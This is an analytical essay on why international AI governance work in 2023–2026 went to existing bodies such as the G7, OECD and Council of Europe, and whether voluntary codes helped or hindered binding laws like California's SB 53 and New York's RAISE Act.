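*How Informality Can Address Emerging Issues* (Morin, Dobson and colleagues, 2019) sorts institutions by how formal they are and how similar their members' views are. It argues that a small, informal group with similar views is best suited to respond first to a new problem, because no fixed mandate limits its agenda and its members can agree faster.

| | Similar members | Diverse members |
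|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | OECD, EU, NATO | UN, International Labour Organization |
| **Informal** | G7 | G20 |

They expect the informal group to move first and then pass the work to a formal body. Their examples include global health, which the leaders took up at their 2000 Okinawa summit, leading to the creation of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They also recommended AI, and autonomous weapons in particular, as a subject for the G7's 2019 summit. The G7 followed a similar sequence four years later in the Hiroshima Process, writing the code and then asking the OECD to monitor it.

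Guey and colleagues make a related point when they describe the Western-led bodies as accepting "a smaller membership as the price of cohesion".

If similarity among members explains the speed, clubs should agree sooner than mixed groups on comparable texts. The evidence is less clear than Morin and colleagues' argument suggests. The UN took longer to agree on its scientific panel than the G7 took to agree on its code, but the countries at Bletchley, which included China, agreed on a declaration about as quickly as the G7 did. Those countries were far more varied than the G7's members, though their declaration was less detailed than the code.

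Similar states can also disagree for a long time, as they did over founding GPAI and over how the treaty should treat private companies. How much a text demands of governments seems to matter at least as much as who is negotiating. The G7 code was much easier for governments to accept because its demands fell on developers.

Similarity also can't explain why the G7 acted in 2023. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) counts the AI commitments at each leaders' summit.

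| Summit year | AI commitments |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1 |
| 2022 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2024 | 25 |

Kirton counts each part of a compound promise separately, so his figure for 2018 is twice the number in the leaders' own list. The group had the same members throughout, but made only two AI commitments in the four years before ChatGPT became a political subject. Even in 2023, only six of the summit's 653 commitments were about AI. That figure leaves out the code, which the leaders welcomed five months later.

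Morin and colleagues also acknowledge that small clubs may be unable to solve global problems and lack the legitimacy of larger bodies. They consider the G7 poorly designed for climate change and trade liberalisation. The same objection applies to AI as long as Chinese developers remain outside the arrangements.

### Work already on the calendar

Scheduling is the easiest explanation to test. It applies only if a decision made before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 named the product or set its deadline. The OECD's revised principles and the Council of Europe's treaty clearly meet this test. GPAI had a deadline for deciding where to house its secretariat but had not decided on a merger. The OECD's new definition partly meets the test, because officials brought it forward from the scheduled review.

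The G7 code and the Reporting Framework were not already scheduled when ChatGPT was released. *Concert Governance* (Hagebölling 2021), an Oxford thesis on how groups such as the G7 steer other organisations, noted that the G7 was seeking a central role in governing technology. But that ambition does not show that either document was planned, and Kirton found no AI commitments from the 2022 summit.

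A body's timetable explains the timing of its work better than the content. The OECD's review, for example, was already due, but its new clause on shutting down unsafe systems drew on the debates at the British summit.

The timetable resulted from earlier choices. By 2019 governments had taken AI principles to the OECD and human rights questions to the Council of Europe. Even GPAI, whose founders had wanted it to be independent, ended up with a secretariat at the OECD. The existing schedule for 2023 and 2024 therefore doesn't explain why governments had chosen these venues. Cost and political control probably explain much of that choice.

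### How the G7 works through the OECD

The G7 has no permanent staff, so it depends on other organisations. Political scientists call the way it enlists them orchestration. In orchestration, a body that lacks the means to act alone persuades another, the intermediary, to influence a third party, the target. The intermediary takes part voluntarily.

Viola (2015), in *Orchestration by design*, applies the idea to the G20's response to the financial crisis of 2008. She distinguishes four ways of governing:

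- Hierarchy means giving orders backed by legal authority.
- Delegation means granting authority to an agent, with formal controls over how the agent uses it.
- Collaboration means that members regulate themselves through voluntary agreements.
- Orchestration means working on others through willing intermediaries.

G20 leaders asked the IMF, the OECD and other organisations to take on tasks and report back. The G20 could not give orders to the IMF or formally delegate to it.

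In the Hiroshima Process, the G7 is the orchestrator, the OECD is the intermediary and AI developers are the targets. The G7 asked the OECD first for analysis and then for a way to monitor the code of conduct. OECD staff did the work and reported back, and the G7 settled the final version of the questions.

The tools were those Hagebölling lists for informal groups: joint requests, convening and co-ordination, endorsement, and material help. Material help seems to have played the smallest part. Viola reports that in 2009 G20 leaders promised the IMF $250 billion in loans from member governments, with another $250 billion to follow. The G7 is not known to have provided a comparable sum with its requests to the OECD.

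Hagebölling also notes that a group can control its intermediary closely and still benefit from its expertise and staff, but that tight control damages the intermediary's credibility and legitimacy, which depend on some independence. This may help explain why the G7 kept a say over the questions but left the OECD to run the register. Companies in Korea or Brazil have more reason to file with an organisation whose AI work includes their governments than with the G7, which excludes them.

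Viola argues that governments choose orchestration because they want some action but disagree about how much. Orchestration lets them influence a whole field without giving a new organisation authority over them. This account fits the G7 in 2023 fairly well, since the EU was finishing a binding AI law while the United States relied mainly on voluntary commitments. An intermediary is also convenient for the members because it can reach beyond the group. The OECD took the G7's code to companies in dozens of countries that had no part in writing it.

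The Loop's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, an article on a political science blog, uses "orchestration" in a less voluntary sense, to mean powerful members dominating decisions in formal organisations. This doesn't describe the OECD's formal rules well. The G7 countries hold seven of the 38 seats on its Council, which needs mutual agreement, so any other member could object. But the G7 countries are among the OECD's largest economies, and a small member would need a strong reason to obstruct a voluntary questionnaire.

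### The case for building from scratch

Before most governments felt any urgency about AI governance, Stix (2021) argued in *Foundations for the Future* that creating a purpose-built AI institution might be quicker, cheaper and more effective than restructuring an existing one. She was referring to specialised work, especially where the volume of work was likely to grow and where countries were moving from principles to regulation or certification. Her main example was a possible European AI agency.

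The argument is persuasive where the existing body would have needed restructuring. The British government could set up a testing institute within months, whereas turning the OECD into a laboratory would have required 38 governments to agree on money, security clearances and access to companies' models. But the institute was also quick because only one government had to approve it. China's proposed organisation, which needs several governments to ratify its founding agreement, has been much slower.

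Most of the five cases didn't require restructuring. The OECD already revised recommendations, the Council of Europe already wrote human rights treaties, and the G7 already issued joint statements and asked others to follow up. Stix's comparison therefore applies most directly to GPAI, whose members could have set up an independent secretariat. No cost for that option has been published, so nobody can say for certain that the merger was cheaper, but it was the less risky choice so close to the deadline.

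Stix also writes that governments often turn to existing institutions, policy texts and legal frameworks at moments of unexpected change, because using what is available can be quicker than developing something new. That speed might help existing bodies do well in a year like 2023. Her two arguments are compatible, since an existing committee can amend a definition before the end of the year but may be a poor place to build a technical inspectorate.

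The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research organisation, reached a similar position when it set out the functions that global AI governance would need. It thought some might require new institutions, but that governments would more often have to extend the mandates and capacities of existing ones. So far, governments have extended mandates much more than capacities.

### Why then, and why there

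The four explanations compete less than they first appear to, because some explain the timing and others explain the venue.

| Case | Best explanation of the timing | Best explanation of the venue |
|---|---|---|
| OECD revision | A review due in 2024, and the EU's timetable for the definition | Only the OECD could revise its own text |
| G7 code | Attention to generative AI after ChatGPT | A small group could agree quickly on a text that bound none of its members |
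| Reporting Framework | The G7 had a code and nobody to monitor it | The OECD had staff and an existing relationship with the G7 |
| GPAI integration | The hosting agreement was about to expire | The joint body avoided the need for a new host and funding agreement |
| Framework Convention | Instructions from member states in June 2022 | The Council of Europe had studied the subject since 2019 and could write treaties |

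The secretariat explanation does not come first in any row. It was probably a background factor in the three OECD cases, where years of staff work had made the organisation look like the natural choice.

Saying that existing bodies "captured" AI governance would be misleading if it means they took work that would otherwise have gone to new institutions. The OECD revised its own principles, and no rival was writing a human rights treaty on AI. The G7 did displace a code planned by the EU and the United States, but both were taking part in the Hiroshima Process. For the Reporting Framework, the governments that wrote the G7 code asked the OECD to take on the monitoring.

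GPAI's expert centres lost control of the main work programme, mostly to the member governments, which approved the merger and now have the final say over the programme.

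## Whether relying on existing bodies helped or hindered stronger rules

Critics of the voluntary texts think the texts made binding rules less likely, because a government that can point to a code of conduct has less reason to legislate. Defenders reply that no binding global agreement could have been reached in 2023, and that common definitions and reporting habits make later laws easier to write. Both claims depend on what governments would have done without the texts, so most of the evidence is indirect.

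### Whether voluntary texts reduced the pressure for law

Three years before the G7 wrote its code, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp wrote in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that crowding out could happen if a government moved an issue to a "toothless forum" to placate people at home.

Voluntary pledges can also weaken over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined commitments by leading AI companies, including those made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. The companies define the risks, choose the tests and can revise their promises without anyone else's agreement, and when one lowers its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. The paper rates these commitments as failing on four of six criteria, and the EU's AI Act as failing on none. These weaknesses are a good reason to want binding laws, but they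 aren't evidence that the pledges kept any from being passed.

The clearest attempt to use the G7's work against a binding rule came in November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations on the AI Act. Germany, France and Italy (2023) circulated an informal paper opposing "un-tested norms" for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the principles the G7 had just agreed. Agence Europe reported that companies would publish data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would get some leeway on sanctions.

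This is what the crowding-out argument predicts, but the attempt largely failed. The final Act regulates general-purpose models and sets extra duties for those that pose systemic risk, a category based partly on the computing power used in training. The three governments might have opposed the rules even without the G7 process, because they also objected that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. The Hiroshima Process gave them an alternative to propose and may have softened the final text, but the paper alone isn't enough to establish that it did.

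The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI had instructions to avoid duplicating existing forums. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend an international AI agency. The body wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Neither reason concerns the work of the G7 or the OECD, though the instructions may have discouraged the body from proposing anything that overlapped with that work.

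According to Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, the General Assembly then did not support the board's proposed fund for AI skills and infrastructure, which the UN Secretariat would have run, and called for using existing mechanisms instead. They attribute this to disagreement over the UN's role and to tension between the United States and China.

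When the Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint its scientific panel, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", The Republic reported. She promised support for "like-minded nations working together". The G7 and the OECD fit that description, but she was objecting to UN authority, and her objection would have applied even if neither body had worked on AI.

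The G7 chair's October 2026 statement is a closer example. It favoured existing OECD tools for practical work but left open the option of a new high-level group, so it is weak evidence that the existing work blocked a new body.

If voluntary texts displaced law, the governments most involved in them should have legislated least. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds no binding law that covers general-purpose AI in Japan, which led the G7's Hiroshima Process. But the EU also took part in that process, and the EU and Brazil together account for more than half the binding provisions in the sample. Chile, Nigeria and South Africa did not help write the G7 code, and they have no such law either. This comparison is crude because there are few cases and the countries differ in many other ways, but it gives little support to the argument that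 voluntary texts crowd out law.

### Whether a binding agreement was available

In *Global AI governance* (2024), Roberts, Hine and colleagues argue that proposals for powerful new institutions ignored the politics of the time. Governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, so they distrust each other's intentions. International organisations have also become harder to work through because they have more members, overlapping mandates and more complicated problems. In theory, an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might have covered the main risks, but the three disagreed about what kind of rules to write.

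Roberts and colleagues add that the most popular model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, dates from 1957 but gained substantial powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Governments also broadly agreed that nuclear weapons threatened human survival, but there was no such consensus about AI.

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing efforts are too weak for the danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers object to relying on voluntary commitments and broad principles, because other high-risk industries face much closer oversight. Treaty supporters also see three weaknesses in national laws alone: the global supply chain for AI hardware makes co-operation necessary to check compliance, harm can cross borders, and governments competing with each other may neglect safety.

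Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty covering AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers of these models would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The plan needs new legal powers but relies partly on institutes that governments have already set up.

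The proposals they reviewed differed widely in their details, with suggested thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some would let only a joint international laboratory train models above a second, higher threshold. In Kingdon's terms, there was political attention but no proposal ready for adoption. This makes it less likely that the G7 code displaced a treaty in 2023, although governments could have used the time since then to prepare one.

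The Council of Europe did finish a binding treaty, the Framework Convention, but negotiators had to drop its bans and let each party decide how to deal with companies. Cihon, Maas and Kemp call this trade-off between wide participation and strong rules the dilemma of breadth and depth. They give the example of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left anyway. The Framework Convention carries a similar risk, since the United States has signed it but not ratified it.

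### One organisation or many

One argument for a central AI organisation is that it could have more power than several separate bodies. Cihon, Maas and Kemp point to the World Trade Organization, whose rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Separate bodies can also undermine each other's goals. For decades, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. A single organisation would also cost less to attend, which matters most to poorer governments and civil society groups.

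Large negotiations, however, are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, whereas the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central organisation also gives lobbyists a single target, and one that survives without achieving much can stand in the way of something better. New organisations can therefore crowd out stronger rules too, since a global AI agency with many members and few powers could relieve the political pressure for such rules just as well as a voluntary code.

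Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommended watching whether the existing bodies' rules conflicted, whether the bodies co-ordinated, and whether they filled gaps by themselves. By late 2026 the OECD, the G7, GPAI and the Council of Europe had done fairly well at avoiding conflict and co-ordinating, since they borrowed each other's wording and built on each other's work. They had done badly at filling gaps, especially in inspection.

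Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen these bodies by having them align their goals, share information and agree on who does what. They suggest using the OECD as a stopgap source of expertise that could publish indicators of good governance and frameworks for harmonising policy. Some governments may ignore a mostly European organisation, so Roberts and colleagues would like the G20 to commission specific projects from the OECD, as the G20 has done on tax. Their model is climate policy after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, when attention shifted from a single global bargain to action by many governments and companies.

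Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that participants in a loose system of existing bodies can avoid responsibility or break promises, and that shared wording can hide disagreement. As an example, they note that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but the EU has bans on facial recognition while China accepts systems that recognise people's ethnicity.

Kerry and colleagues go further and treat the number of forums as an advantage. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. They argue that several bodies can try different approaches at once, and that small groups such as the G7 can start work that the OECD and others then spread. One of the four researchers, the former OECD official Andrew Wyckoff, helped to build the system they are defending.

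Kerry and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the comparison to the internet, which is that networks spread harmful information faster and engineers had to add security afterward. Supporters of a treaty want to avoid repeating that sequence with AI. Having many forums also helps only if at least one of them can do what is needed, such as inspecting companies.

Peer review is stronger than a questionnaire but does not require a treaty. The UN advisory board cites the Financial Action Task Force, which works on money laundering. The task force has no treaty, but it runs peer reviews, and governments and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. The OECD could have organised similar reviews of developers' answers under the G7 code, and these checks might have mattered more than legal force.

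### The countries outside the room

The UN advisory board's best-known finding is that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all seven. The board's sample consisted of:

- the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, both from 2019
- a GPAI ministerial declaration from 2022
- a G7 ministers' statement from 2023
- the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations
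- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty

The board counted countries that had endorsed the relevant documents. Belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
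| African | 54 | 48 |

The result depends on which initiatives the board counted. Only G7 members could have a perfect score, because one of the seven documents is a G7 statement. The board also left out regional initiatives and UN texts. If it had included UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 UNESCO members adopted, almost no countries would have counted as excluded. But the count does show how few countries helped to shape the texts that companies and legislators have used most.

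Participation has widened since 2024, partly through Japan's Friends Group. More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the 2026 New Delhi summit, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). At the UN's new dialogue, Guterres said that every country would "have a seat at the table of AI" for the first time. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that he also presented the dialogue as complementing the work of the OECD and the G7.

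Much of this growth consists of governments endorsing texts that others wrote. A country that joins the Friends Group in 2026, for example, has no say over the 2023 code. The advisory board had warned that openness to new supporters might not deliver representation quickly or broadly enough.

Researchers at Cambridge think the focus on Western-led initiatives overlooks where many governments do their work on AI. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) reports that they studied 327 documents from the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. They found that regional forums pursue similar aims by different means, such as supervised trials of new products in the Asia-Pacific and more representative data in Africa. The study is a useful corrective to the UN's count, but the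 G20 and APEC both include the United States, so it is weaker evidence of the influence of the 118 excluded countries than its title implies.

### Whether the groundwork reached binding law

Voluntary texts can become binding when legislators copy them or refer to them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes laws that refer to outside technical standards. Legislators copied the OECD's definition of AI, and not only in Europe. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, uses much the same wording, defining an AI model partly by its ability to "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". Legislators in the EU and California therefore start from almost the same description of what they regulate, which is good evidence for the groundwork argument, although a definition imposes no duties.

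The evidence is weaker for the G7 code and the Reporting Framework. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) discusses a scheme that treats some texts as "anchors" and others as "hooks" that build on them. The scheme links the Reporting Framework to the AI Act's transparency duties. A company may well reuse its answers to the framework's questionnaire when it prepares for the Act, but the EU passed the Act before the questionnaire opened, so the questionnaire can't have shaped those duties. Participants in the discussion also warned that harmonising rules can pull everyone towards the lowest common denominator.

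Some writers expect soft law to lead to a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls soft law a transitional tool and cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments co-ordinate their export controls. Wassenaar is a mixed precedent because it has stayed voluntary since 1996, although its members give it force through their own export laws. Something similar may be happening with AI disclosure, where the binding duties have come from legislatures.

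| | OECD Reporting Framework | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | February 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who reports | Eligible organisations that volunteer | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety policies | Answers to a questionnaire | Large developers must publish a framework | Developers must publish a framework |
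| Serious incidents | No duty to report them | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Penalty | Possible removal from the list | Fines | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

The trade publication The Paypers reported on the New York rules in November 2026, when the state opened registration for developers. Both laws cover fewer organisations and subjects than the OECD's questionnaire, but companies can't opt out of them. Meta and xAI have never filed a report with the OECD, but if their models and revenue meet a state's thresholds, they have to disclose their safety policies there.

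These laws are consistent with both accounts. Leading developers had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the G7 had asked for published risk policies in its code. Legislators may have found it easier to require something that companies were already doing, which would support the groundwork argument. But California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Existing voluntary practice may have made disclosure seem like enough, without tougher safety duties, which would be crowding out. Without evidence of how legislators weighed the international texts, it isn't possible to tell from the laws' timing and content which account is right. Both effects could also have occurred at once, making a disclosure law more likely and a stricter law less likely.

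The laws weaken one common defence of voluntary codes, that technology moves too fast for legislation. California's disclosure rules took effect a little over two years after the G7 finished its code. Illinois has gone further than either state in the table. Its law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.
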